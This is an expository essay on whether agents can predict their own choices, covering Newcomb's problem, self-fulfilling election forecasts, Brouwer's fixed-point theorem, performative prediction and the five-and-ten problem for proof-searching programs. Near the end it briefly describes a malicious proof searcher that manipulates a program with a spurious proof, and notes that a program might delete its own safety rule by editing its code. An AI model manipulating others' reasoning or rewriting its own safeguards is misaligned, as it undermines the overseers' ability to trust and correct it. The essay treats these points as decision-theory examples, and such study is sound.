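Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) names James Joyce and Alan Hájek as two others who hold that people can assign probabilities to what they are deciding. Joyce, a decision theorist, agrees with Spohn that these beliefs don't help show which act is rational, but he thinks agency would be impossible without them. On his view, making up your mind includes coming to believe you will do the thing, and because that belief helps make itself true, you can adopt it without waiting for evidence. This is close to Ismael's point about answers that can't be wrong. Joyce's account covers certainty that comes from deciding, and it also suggests that a person given a confident forecast before deciding need not simply defer to it.

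Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that the strong thesis would often make the usual formula for conditional probability fail. The formula defines the probability of a consequence given an act by dividing by the probability of the act, but under the strong thesis the act would have no probability once someone began to deliberate. Levi would accept this result, since he thinks theories of choice can take the conditional probabilities as basic.

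Hájek also points out that a bookmaker who gives odds on what you will do shows no disrespect for your freedom, and asks why it should be different when you do the same. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, answers with an example from Berislav Marušić. You are thinking of running a marathon, and you have kept about 30 per cent of your past exercise resolutions. In a second case you are sure to train, but the marathon admits runners by lottery and you have a 30 per cent chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. The two figures differ in significance for you, because you can decide to keep training but can't decide to win a lottery. If you bet against yourself in the first case just as you would in the second, you would be treating your training as if it weren't up to you.

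Vavova thinks your record should still inform what you do. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid trying in a stressful month. This seems right, and it explains why the figure doesn't settle the question. The 30 per cent describes how your past resolutions turned out given how you went about them, and you are now deciding how to go about this one.

This leaves open whether someone can deliberate while *certain* of the result. Suppose the café customer is certain that she will order soup, because the waiter's predictions have never been wrong. She can still compare soup with salad. If soup seems better, she learns why the waiter was right. If salad seems much better, she has a reason to doubt him, and she is deliberating only if she can take that reason seriously. So she can accept the prediction and still be deciding, provided that she would give up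 her certainty if the comparison gave her reason to. Levi would say that she has then reopened the question and was not certain while she deliberated. The remaining disagreement is largely about how firm a belief has to be to count as certainty.

### Why accepting a prediction need not mean giving up

In some experiments, people who had read texts arguing for determinism became more likely to cheat or to behave vindictively. Holton (2009), in *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will*, attributes this to weakened *self-efficacy*, people's confidence that they can do what they set out to do. Keeping a resolution takes effort, and people easily mistake determinism for the fatalist view that effort makes no difference. This explanation is simpler than supposing that most people think determinism removes responsibility, because it doesn't require them to hold any theory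 of free will. The effect on behaviour may not be real, however, since a 2022 meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues found little evidence that such texts change how people act.

Ancient critics of the Stoics used the same mistake in the Lazy Argument. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. But you may be fated to recover *because* you call a doctor, so "You will recover" does not imply "You will recover whatever you do."

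The same goes for a told prediction, even a certain one. Suppose a runner learns from a perfectly reliable source that she will finish the marathon. If she decides that training is now pointless and stops, she won't finish, so the source can't have been perfectly reliable. Such a source could have told her this only if she was going to keep training after hearing it. So if she is certain that she will finish, she can also be certain that she will train.

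A prediction of failure is more dangerous. "You will drop out in the second month" may come true because the runner believes it and stops trying, although she would have finished if she had heard nothing. Her dropping out then doesn't show that effort would have been wasted. If "You will finish" would also have come true had the coach said it, the coach bears some of the responsibility for choosing to predict failure. Vavova has the same worry about what to tell women who are considering a career in philosophy, where they hold only about a sixth of full-time posts.

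### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Payoffs can make it hard to act as predicted. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a small box contains $1,000 and a large box is closed. You may take the large box alone or both boxes. A very good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem, because reasoning from the predictor's record commits you to probabilities for your own choice. Rabinowicz shows how with some algebra. Suppose the large box is full for 90 per cent of people who take one box and 10 per cent of people who take both. Suppose also that 90 per cent of people with a full box take only that box, as do 10 per cent of people with an empty one. These four figures are consistent only if the overall probability of taking one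 box is one half. If you apply them to yourself, you therefore assign a probability of one half to taking one box, whether or not you meant to predict your own choice.

If the large box is made transparent, seeing it full amounts to being told "You will take one", and seeing it empty amounts to being told "You will take both." If we assume for now that the predictor has to send a true message, what you see depends on what you would do if you saw a full box and what you would do if you saw an empty one.

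| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Messages that can be true | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | "You will take one" | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Neither | None, because the game cannot go ahead |
| Take both | Take both | "You will take both" | $1,000 |

A predictor can correctly tell people "You will take one" only if they would take one box on seeing it full. If they would also take both boxes on seeing it empty, either message would be correct, and the predictor decides whether they become rich. No predictor can be right in this game about contrarian people, who would take both boxes on seeing it full and one on seeing it empty.

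Both difficulties disappear if the rules are changed slightly, so that the predictor fills the large box exactly when it predicts that you *would* take only that box if you saw it full. Everyone in the first two rows then gets the million. The contrarian player finds the large box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. The predictor has still made no mistake, because an empty box no longer means "You will take both."

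Suppose you see that the box is already full, so taking both boxes would give you $1,001,000. If the predictor never errs, nobody collects that sum, because anyone who would take both boxes on seeing a full one sees an empty one instead. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, a few people do collect it, but people who always take both boxes still win an average of only $11,000. People who take one box when it is full and both when it is empty win an average of $990,010.

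If you could choose in advance what sort of person to be, you should choose to be someone who leaves the small box. Once you are in front of the full box, leaving the small one costs you $1,000 and gains you nothing. Decision theorists disagree about which of these facts should guide you. The message "You will take one" doesn't settle the matter, because being told that you will take one box is not a reason to do so.

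If you are certain that the predictor cannot err, and it has predicted that you will take one box, then you are certain that you will take one box. On Levi's view, taking both is then no longer an option. Yet the small box is still within reach, and if you picked it up, you would discover that the predictor could err. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, both options are open on anyone's view, and you can really be tempted to take both boxes.

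### Death in Damascus

Fred defies predictions because he is perverse. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described an agent with ordinary motives who does the same. A man in Damascus knows that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He also knows that Death is good at predicting what people do and is already waiting in either Damascus or Aleppo. The man wants only to be in whichever city Death is not in.

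If the man comes to think he will go to Aleppo, he has evidence that Death is there, which is a reason to stay in Damascus. If he then comes to think he will stay, he has evidence that Death is in Damascus, which is a reason to leave. The same happens if a friend he trusts tells him where he will go. As long as he treats Death's location as settled and only asks which city looks safer, he will want to do the opposite of whatever he hears. Rabinowicz uses the case against Spohn because the man's changing probabilities for his own choice explain why he can't settle on a city.

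Askell suggests that if people are free to choose, it may sometimes be impossible to predict what they will do, even with full information about them and their situation, and even if they don't decide at random. Death in Damascus makes that look plausible, since every prediction the man makes about himself gives him a reason to do the opposite. But if his reasoning follows a fixed course until he has to leave or stay, an outsider with full information could still predict his choice correctly, provided the prediction is kept secret from him.

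The man can accept one forecast of himself without wanting to defy it. Suppose he thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability *p*, and that Death is there with the same probability. His chance of escaping is then 1 − *p* if he goes and *p* if he stays in Damascus. He prefers to go when *p* is below one half and to stay when it is above. At one half, the cities seem equally safe to him, and he may as well toss a coin. If a friend told him "You will go to Aleppo", he would have a reason to stay, but "There is an even chance that you will go" could be correct.

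## A published forecast of an election

A newspaper that publishes an election forecast tells voters what they are about to do. Some may join the side that seems to be winning, which political scientists call a *bandwagon effect*. Others may rally to the side that is behind, an *underdog effect*. Either reaction can make the forecast wrong, even if it would have been right had the newspaper kept it secret.

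In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible for this reason (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Trying to allow for the public's reaction seems to lead to the same endless regress that MacKay later described.

Two papers answered this worry in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices and social events in general. Both papers proved that if the result varies continuously (without jumps) with the published figure, at least one figure will come true if published.

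### Solving for the right figure

Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a newspaper publishes a forecast that her share will be *x*, her actual share will be 0.62 − 0.2*x*. This is a mild underdog effect, in which each extra point in the forecast lowers her share by a fifth of a point.

Publishing 52 per cent gives her 51.6 per cent, so the forecast is slightly too high. Publishing 51.6 gives her 51.68, and publishing 51.68 gives her 51.664. As with the breathing rate, the forecaster can skip these corrections by solving *x* = 0.62 − 0.2*x*. The solution is 0.62/1.2, or about 51.67 per cent, and she gets that share if the newspaper publishes it.

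A correct forecast can exist even when successive corrections do not settle down. Suppose voters react more strongly, so that for published figures *x* between 40 and 60 per cent the candidate gets 1.27 − 1.5*x*. Publishing 52 gives her 49, publishing 49 gives her 53.5, and publishing 53.5 gives her 46.75, so each correction misses by more than the one before. But publishing 50.8 per cent gives her exactly that share, because 1.27 − 1.5 × 0.508 = 0.508. Roger Buck, who devised the example of the wheat growers, read the theorem as requiring the corrections to settle down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake.

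The same method helps Buck's economist. Suppose that growers who expect a price of *P* dollars plant an amount of wheat that brings the price to 360 − 0.5*P*. Without a forecast, they expect last year's price of 320 dollars, plant too much and get 200. If the economist publishes a forecast of 200 and they believe it, they plant less and get 260. A forecast of 240 would be correct, because growers who believed it would get 240.

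### Why a jump matters

Now suppose that the candidate gets 45 per cent of the vote if the published figure is above 50 per cent, and 55 per cent otherwise. The electorate as a whole is then a contrarian agent, and no published figure can be correct, because any figure above 50 per cent leads to a result below 50 per cent, and any other figure leads to a result above it.

On a graph of the result against the published figure, a forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the result can't be below zero, and ends on or below it, because the result can't be above 100 per cent. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, but a curve with a jump can get from one side to the other without touching it. If the result falls steadily from 55 to 45 per cent as the published figure rises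 from 49 to 51, instead of jumping, then publishing 50 per cent works.

An individual voter's choice does change abruptly, since each person either votes for the candidate or doesn't. But if a million voters change their minds at a million different published figures, the total changes gradually. The total jumps only if many voters change their minds at the same figure. That is most likely at one half, where the headline changes from defeat to victory.

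A further condition for prices is that they stay within limits. If publishing any price made the actual price one dollar higher than the published one, the actual price would respond without a jump, but no forecast would be correct. Vote shares meet this condition because they can't leave the range from 0 to 100 per cent.

With three parties, a forecast has three shares that add up to 100 per cent, and publishing one party's share may move votes between the other two, so checking whether a curve crosses a line is no longer enough. Each possible forecast can be pictured as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for one party winning every vote. The voters' reaction takes each point to a point in the same triangle. A theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it was. This holds for any number of parties.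 It would not hold for a shape with a hole in it, such as a ring, because a quarter turn moves every point of the ring and the centre, which would stay fixed in a solid disc, is missing.

### More than one correct figure

The theorem guarantees at least one correct figure, but there may be several. Suppose that, because of a strong bandwagon effect, the candidate gets 45 per cent of the vote if the published figure is 47.5 or lower, and 55 per cent if it is 52.5 or higher, with a steady rise in between. Forecasts of 45, 50 and 55 per cent would all come true, so the newspaper could choose the winner by choosing which of them to publish.

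*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models populations with two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors who withdraw their savings if they expect a run on the bank. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect others to take. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, whatever the forecaster announces comes true. A secret prediction is generally harder to get right in such a population, because the outcome depends on what people happen to expect.

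The result is reversed if trackers only half believe the forecaster. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, the forecaster announces that seven eighths of people will cooperate, knowing that the true proportion will be half of whatever is announced. The public forecast is false, but the forecaster can privately and correctly predict seven sixteenths.

### Does the theorem apply to voters?

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same complaint in a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement* in 1998, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

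This is right about a single choice between soup and salad, but it matters much less for a large electorate. Suppose there are a million voters, and that adding one vote to the published total never changes the actual total by more than 1,000. A published total of zero can't be too high. If we raise it one vote at a time, we either reach a total that is exactly right or go straight from one that is too low to one that is too high. In the second case, the low total is within 1,000 votes of the result, or 0.1 per cent of the electorate. An exactly correct forecast may be impossible because voters come in whole numbers, but a forecast can still be correct to about the nearest half per cent.

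Barrow also wanted to remove an apparent conflict between Simon's theorem and the arguments of Popper and MacKay. The theorem does not conflict with the part of MacKay's argument that succeeds, because it concerns forecasts of a vote share, which is not a state specification.

Aubert next objected that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* likewise argues that Simon's proof depends mainly on its assumptions about society. That is true, since only evidence about voters could show that they react without a jump. But Morgenstern's side had argued that a correct public forecast is impossible simply because voters react to it, and the theorem alone shows that this doesn't follow.

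Aubert also thought the proof unnecessary, because pollsters had already published forecasts that came true. One such forecast is enough to refute the claim that correct published forecasts are impossible. But it may have come true only because voters ignored it, and the theorem also covers voters who react strongly.

### Can the forecaster find the figure?

The forecaster has to know the numbers 0.62 and 0.2 to solve *x* = 0.62 − 0.2*x*. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that a correct figure may therefore exist without anyone learning it. The forecaster can't find it by trial and error either, because each election happens only once.

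How much this matters depends on how strongly voters react. If half as many react as the forecaster assumed, the candidate gets 0.57 − 0.1*x*, and the correct forecast is 51.82 per cent instead of 51.67. A forecaster who publishes 51.67 is then wrong by less than a fifth of a point, which is much smaller than ordinary polling error. For a reaction this mild, Grunberg and Modigliani were right to conclude in 1954 that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction.

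Forecasting several quantities at once raises a further problem. *Variations on the Theme of Conning in Mathematical Economics* (Velupillai, 2007) quotes the logician Georg Kreisel's observation that a computable rule in two or more dimensions may have no fixed point that a computer can calculate. No general method can therefore find the exact figures. A forecaster who knows the reaction could still check a fine grid of possible forecasts until one missed by less than a tenth of a point, which is accurate enough for a newspaper.

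Correct public forecasts are harder to guarantee in economics than in elections. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of markets under uncertainty, and found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

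### How much do forecasts move voters?

*Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that researchers still disagree on whether leaders or underdogs usually gain, and suggests that the answer might depend on the country and the kind of election. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues argue in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that bandwagon voters follow a mental shortcut, while underdog voters act from a concern for fairness. In a survey experiment with American citizens, Besco (2016) found that party supporters were less likely to back a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often discussed their vote with others.

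The effect on turnout has better evidence. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) compared presenting a forecast as a candidate's expected share of the vote with presenting it as the candidate's chance of winning. In the first experiment, a 55 per cent share of the vote corresponded to an 87 per cent chance of winning.

That experiment showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. People who read that their preferred candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected her, on average, to get 56.5 per cent. People who read that she had an 87 per cent chance of winning expected her to get 64.6 per cent. Some had confused the two numbers. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, about one in twelve gave an expected vote share within one percentage point of that chance.

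The second experiment was a game with 1,171 players and five rounds. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them a vote share and a chance of winning, both chosen at random. Moving the chance of winning 20 points away from 50 per cent lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and moving it 40 points away lowered voting by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2).

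Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the vote share, but they tested only shares from 40 to 60 per cent, so they could have missed a modest effect. They acknowledge that staying at home in a game isn't the same as staying at home on election day.

They also cite a study of real elections by Rebecca Morton and colleagues, which looked at French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. It found that this lowered turnout by about 12 percentage points. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast made weeks earlier, so this figure is probably near the upper end of the effect a forecast could have on turnout.

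Lower turnout doesn't by itself make a forecast of vote shares wrong. Suppose 520 people intend to vote for the leader and 480 for her opponent. If a confident forecast keeps 5 per cent of each group at home, she still gets 52 per cent. If it keeps 5 per cent of her supporters at home but none of her opponent's, she gets 494 of 974 votes, or 50.7 per cent. In the game, players were about as likely to stay at home when their team was ahead as when it was behind. But in 2016 the American websites that published chances of winning had mostly left-leaning audiences, so Westwood and colleagues think the forecasts may have kept more of Hillary Clinton's supporters at home than Donald Trump's, though they did not measure this directly.

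On these figures, real reactions are large enough to matter in a close race, but a forecaster who ignored them would usually be wrong by at most a point or two.

### Telling one person a probability

Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous range of possible predictions, such as vote shares. The café customer orders either soup or salad, and if the waiter can predict only "soup" or "salad", the theorem doesn't apply. The same is true of the box with two lights, which has no button between red and green. But the waiter could instead tell the customer the probability that she will order soup.

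*Fixed points and free will*, an online essay, uses this idea to answer the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argued that if physics determines what he will do, somebody should be able to give him an unconditional prediction that already allows for all his reactions, and that he would then do the opposite. The essay replies that a simple computer program can also do the opposite of what is predicted, but that the case changes if the agent acts with some probability and the forecaster may predict any probability.

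Let *p* be the probability of doing A that the forecaster tells the agent. Whether a correct forecast exists depends on how the agent responds:

- An agent that does A exactly when *p* is below 50 per cent has no correct forecast. It is certain to do A or certain not to, so only 100 or 0 per cent could be correct. Told 100, it doesn't do A, and told 0, it does.
- An agent that does A with probability 1 − *p* has one correct forecast. Told 80 per cent, it does A with a probability of 20 per cent, but told 50 per cent, it does A with a probability of 50 per cent.

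Both agents tend to act against the forecast they hear, but only the first agent's response has a jump. If an agent's probabilities vary continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists for any number of possible actions. This is why the man in Damascus could accept a forecast that gave him an even chance of going to Aleppo. The guarantee applies to agents whose behaviour involves chance. If the past and the laws of nature fix what an agent will do after hearing "50 per cent", its action already has a probability of 0 or 1, and the forecast can be correct only as a record of how often such agents do A.

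The essay also suggests a test of free will. People who believe in a freedom incompatible with determinism think a free person could always defy a forecast, which requires a response with a jump. Physics seems to contain no true jumps, since even a transistor responds gradually to changes in voltage. The essay argues that if people also respond continuously, that would count against this kind of freedom.

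The test would not work with forecasts in words or figures. A telephone can react in opposite ways to the messages "49%" and "50%", although each of its transistors responds gradually, because there is no message between the two. A person can do the same. So if forecasts come in whole percentages, an agent can defy all of them even if the physics is continuous and the agent has no special freedom.

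### Accuracy over many forecasts

A school that predicts which students will drop out makes thousands of forecasts, and can learn from the results. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that change what they forecast. Their framework is somewhat like a response table, but it describes how the data depend on the forecasting rule in use. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters rewarded for accuracy. It calls a prediction a fixed point if the prediction matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

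Most work in this field had assumed that outcomes change gradually with the forecast. This assumption often fails in schools, where counsellors may give extra help to every student whose forecast falls on one side of a cut-off. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves, without this assumption, that a forecaster can efficiently find accurate forecasts however people react. The proof assumes only that outcomes stay within limits, that the forecast affects the outcome but not the facts it is based on, and that people keep reacting in the same way.

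"Accurate" here means accurate on average. Let *x* be what the forecaster knows about a student, *p* the forecast and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the student drops out and 0 if not. The forecaster chooses a set of tests, each of which gives a weight *c*(*x*, *p*) to every case. The forecasts pass if the average of *c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*) is close to zero for every test. If the weight is always 1, the average forecast has to be close to the overall dropout rate. If the weight is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, the average forecast for girls has to be close to the dropout rate among girls.

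The method has two stages. In the first, the forecaster makes one forecast at a time and sees what happens before making the next. One suitable procedure, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, gives more weight to the errors of past forecasts that resemble the one being considered. The forecaster then chooses a figure at which the weighted errors add up to zero. If the sum would be positive for every figure, or negative for every figure, the forecast is 0 or 1. In the second stage, the forecaster keeps all the rules used so far and picks one at random for each new student. The average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases reduce it to about a tenth.

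Simon's proof requires the voters' reaction to the forecast to be continuous. Here, only the forecaster's weights need to be continuous, meaning that they change gradually from one figure to the next.

Suppose the electorate with the jump voted every week, giving the candidate 45 per cent if the forecast was above one half and 55 per cent otherwise. A newspaper could publish 50 per cent in slightly more than half of the weeks, chosen at random, and 50.1 per cent in the others. The forecasts and the results would both average about 50.05 per cent, but every forecast would be about five points too high or too low. Anyone who grouped the weeks by forecast would notice the errors at once, but a test whose weights change only gradually treats 50 and 50.1 as almost the same. This method is a real solution for a school with thousands of students, but it doesn't give a newspaper a correct forecast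 for an election held once.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass all such tests and still be nearly useless. In the example, the probability of an event is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if it is more. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50 per cent with forecasts just above it passes the tests, but the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Their average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as that of the worst fixed forecast. Always forecasting 0 per cent would make the event happen only one time in a hundred and reduce the average squared error to 0.01.

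Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should sometimes influence events, not just predict them accurately. But in this example a forecast of 100 per cent would also have an error of 0.01, because the event would happen 99 per cent of the time. If the event is dropping out of school, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps nearly all students in school to the one that leads nearly all of them to drop out.

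## A program that searches for proofs about its own action

The waiter, Anna and the newspaper all predict what other people will do. A computer program can predict its own action if it has its own source code and works out what that code will do. If it finishes this reasoning before it acts, it has told itself a prediction.

The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*. A program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and its only aim is to get as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that has the complete code for itself and its surroundings, makes no logical mistake, and takes the five.

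### How a program can contain its own description

A program can use its own complete text, even though a finite text can't contain a full copy of itself with something added. This follows from the *recursion theorem*, which the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. According to the theorem, if a program can do something with the text of any program it is given, then there is also a program that does the same thing with its own text.

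The trick is to use one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as material. It works in English too:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The whole instruction can be rebuilt from the quoted part, even though no part of it is a copy of the whole.

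So a complete self-description need not change what it describes. A program's text stays the same when the program reconstructs it. MacKay was concerned with changing states, and reconstructing the text does change the program's working memory. But a memory can also hold a short recipe for working out its entire contents, including the recipe, so it doesn't need room for a full copy. MacKay's condensed argument still stands, because it depends only on whether the subject accepts the description.

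Hartley Rogers proved a related theorem that, for any mechanical rule for rewriting programs, at least one program behaves exactly the same after rewriting as before. This is compatible with the existence of contrarian agents because some programs never answer. Suppose the rule turns each program into one that runs the original and then gives the opposite answer. If the original runs forever without answering, so does the rewritten version, and their behaviour is the same. The box with two lights can't do this, because one of its lights has to come on at noon.

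### Why the program takes the five

Demski and Garrabrant's program uses a formal system that can encode facts about programs, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "If the program takes the five, it gets *x* dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets *y* dollars." If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

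The program can find such a proof, although we would expect it not to. In this kind of logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. So if the program takes the five, the statement "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true. The program can prove this statement before it chooses, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

By *Löb's theorem*, if Peano arithmetic or a similar system proves "If P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So although everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, the system can prove "If P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Kurt Gödel had constructed a sentence that is true exactly if it is *not* provable, and had shown that it is true but unprovable. Henkin asked whether a sentence that is true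 exactly if it *is* provable can be proved. Löb's theorem implies that it can, and the sentence is therefore true.

The proof is short. Let □ now mean "it is provable that", and suppose the system proves □P → P. Gödel's methods give a sentence B equivalent to □B → P.

1. If B is provable, then so is □B → P. The system can also prove that B is provable, so it can prove P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □B → □P.
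2. Together with □P → P, this gives □B → P.
3. But □B → P is equivalent to B, so the system has proved B.
4. It can therefore prove □B, and by line 2 it proves P.

Let P be "If the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0." Suppose P is provable. If the program searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the five, because $5 is more than $0. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this conditional from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

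Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It works like a self-consistent prediction, because finding the proof makes the program act in a way that makes P true. More thought won't correct the program, since P is true.

When more than one self-consistent prediction exists, the teller can decide what happens, and so can whoever supplies a proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 forum post, describes a program that receives a proof from a separate proof searcher, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. A malicious searcher can give it a valid but spurious proof that the worse action is better. The program can also receive a spurious proof by accident. If short proofs are tried first, the program will take the ten in the simple version of the problem, because it is easy to prove from the code that the ten pays $10. But if the program's surroundings do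 a long calculation before paying for the ten, a non-spurious proof has to include that calculation. A spurious proof can skip it, so it may be found first.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out how the order of the search determines the choice. The program has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a statement has a proof. For each bill, the program goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first that it can prove. Suppose the list for the ten starts with $0 and the list for the five starts with $1. If the program could prove that it won't take the ten, it could also prove that the ten pays $0, and would record that. It would record either $1 or the true figure, $5, for the five, and would take the five because both are more than $0. So if it is provable that the program won't take the ten, then it won't.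 By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the program won't take the ten, and the program takes the five.

### The chicken rule

The problem arises when the program can prove that it won't take some action. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to prevent this, which Vladimir Slepnev used in a 2011 post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, which the post tries to make precise. Under the rule, the program first checks, for each action, whether there is a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Nesov's earlier wording was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, so it is often known as the *chicken rule*.

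If the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, the program never finds such a proof:

1. Suppose the system proves, of at least one action, that the program won't do it.
2. The program does the first such action it comes to.
3. The system has then proved something false, so it is not sound.

The program therefore never has to carry out the rule, but having it prevents spurious proofs. The system can prove from the code that if the program takes the ten, it gets $10. If the system could also prove that the program gets $0 in that case, it could prove that the program doesn't take the ten, because the program can't get both amounts. We have just shown that a sound system can't prove this. So the program can prove only the real payoffs, and it takes the ten. Slepnev shows in the same way that the program takes one box and gets the million in a version of Newcomb's problem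 where the predictor runs the program's own code.

No real computer has a halting oracle, but a real program can apply the rule to proofs up to a fixed length. Whoever chooses that length needs to know roughly how long the genuine proofs are. Benson-Tilsen also objects that the program seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. Yet for the programs in that paper, the only search order guaranteed to lead to the best action amounts to the chicken rule. The program must first look, for every action, for a proof that the action gives the highest payoff imaginable. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that taking it would give that payoff, which would lead it to take the action despite its proof.

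### What an outsider can prove

We have just proved that the program takes the ten, but the program's own system can't prove this. If it did, it would also prove that the program doesn't take the five, and the rule would then make the program take the five.

Our proof assumed that the system is sound, which the system itself can't prove. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot even prove that it is consistent. But the usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, so an observer who reasons from them can prove that the program takes the ten. If an engineer rebuilds the program to use set theory too, the observer needs a still stronger system. As with predictors that have a time limit, every program of this kind is opaque to its own system, but some stronger system can prove what it will do.

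The observer's prediction makes no difference if the program ignores it. But suppose an engineer adds "This program takes the ten" to the program's axioms. If the new axiom were true, the enlarged system would still be sound, so it couldn't prove that the program won't take the five. But it can prove this, because a program that takes the ten doesn't take the five. The axiom is therefore false, and the program takes the five. By the same reasoning, if the engineer adds "This program takes the five", the program takes the ten. The program is a contrarian agent with respect to predictions that it accepts as axioms.

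MacKay's thesis that no prediction of a free choice has an unconditional claim to the agent's assent fails for Coghill's example of the breakfast without beans. For this program the thesis is a theorem, since neither prediction is correct for the program to believe. The program cannot prove what it will do because it cannot prove that its own system is sound, and because its designer gave it a rule to act contrary to any such proof. This differs from MacKay's explanation, since the program has a complete and correct description of its own code.

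In a discussion below *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, one commenter points out that programs with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule. Suppose a program first checks whether it can prove that taking the ten pays $10, the best result available, and takes the ten immediately if so. The system can prove from the code that taking the ten pays $10. It can also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the program takes the ten. The program still acts sensibly even though its action can be proved in advance, and it would be odd to call it less free than the program with the chicken rule. A program's inability to prove its own action is a result of how it was designed, like the crossed wires in the box.

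People seem to be more like the second program. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the ten and, when she considers taking the five, can only think, "I'd have to be blind!" The thought is absurd but harmless, because it still counts against taking the five. Demski and Garrabrant can't yet explain how people avoid reaching equally absurd conclusions about the ten.

### Being almost certain

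The chicken rule only prevents a program from proving which action it will take. The program can still be 99 per cent confident that its proof system is sound, and so about as confident that it will take the ten. The rule leaves open whether such confidence causes the same trouble for an agent that relies on probabilities.

The usual formula for how likely a result is given an action divides by the probability of the action, so an agent that is certain it won't take the ten has to divide by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't make the answer sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a robot almost always goes left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go badly too, so it expects going right to be a disaster. If that is why it goes left, its reasoning is faulty, because it has learned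 nothing about the path on the right.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents the best-developed theory of probabilities for mathematical facts, including facts about what a program will do. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, so a price of 80 cents for a share that pays $1 if a statement is true represents a probability of 80 per cent. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

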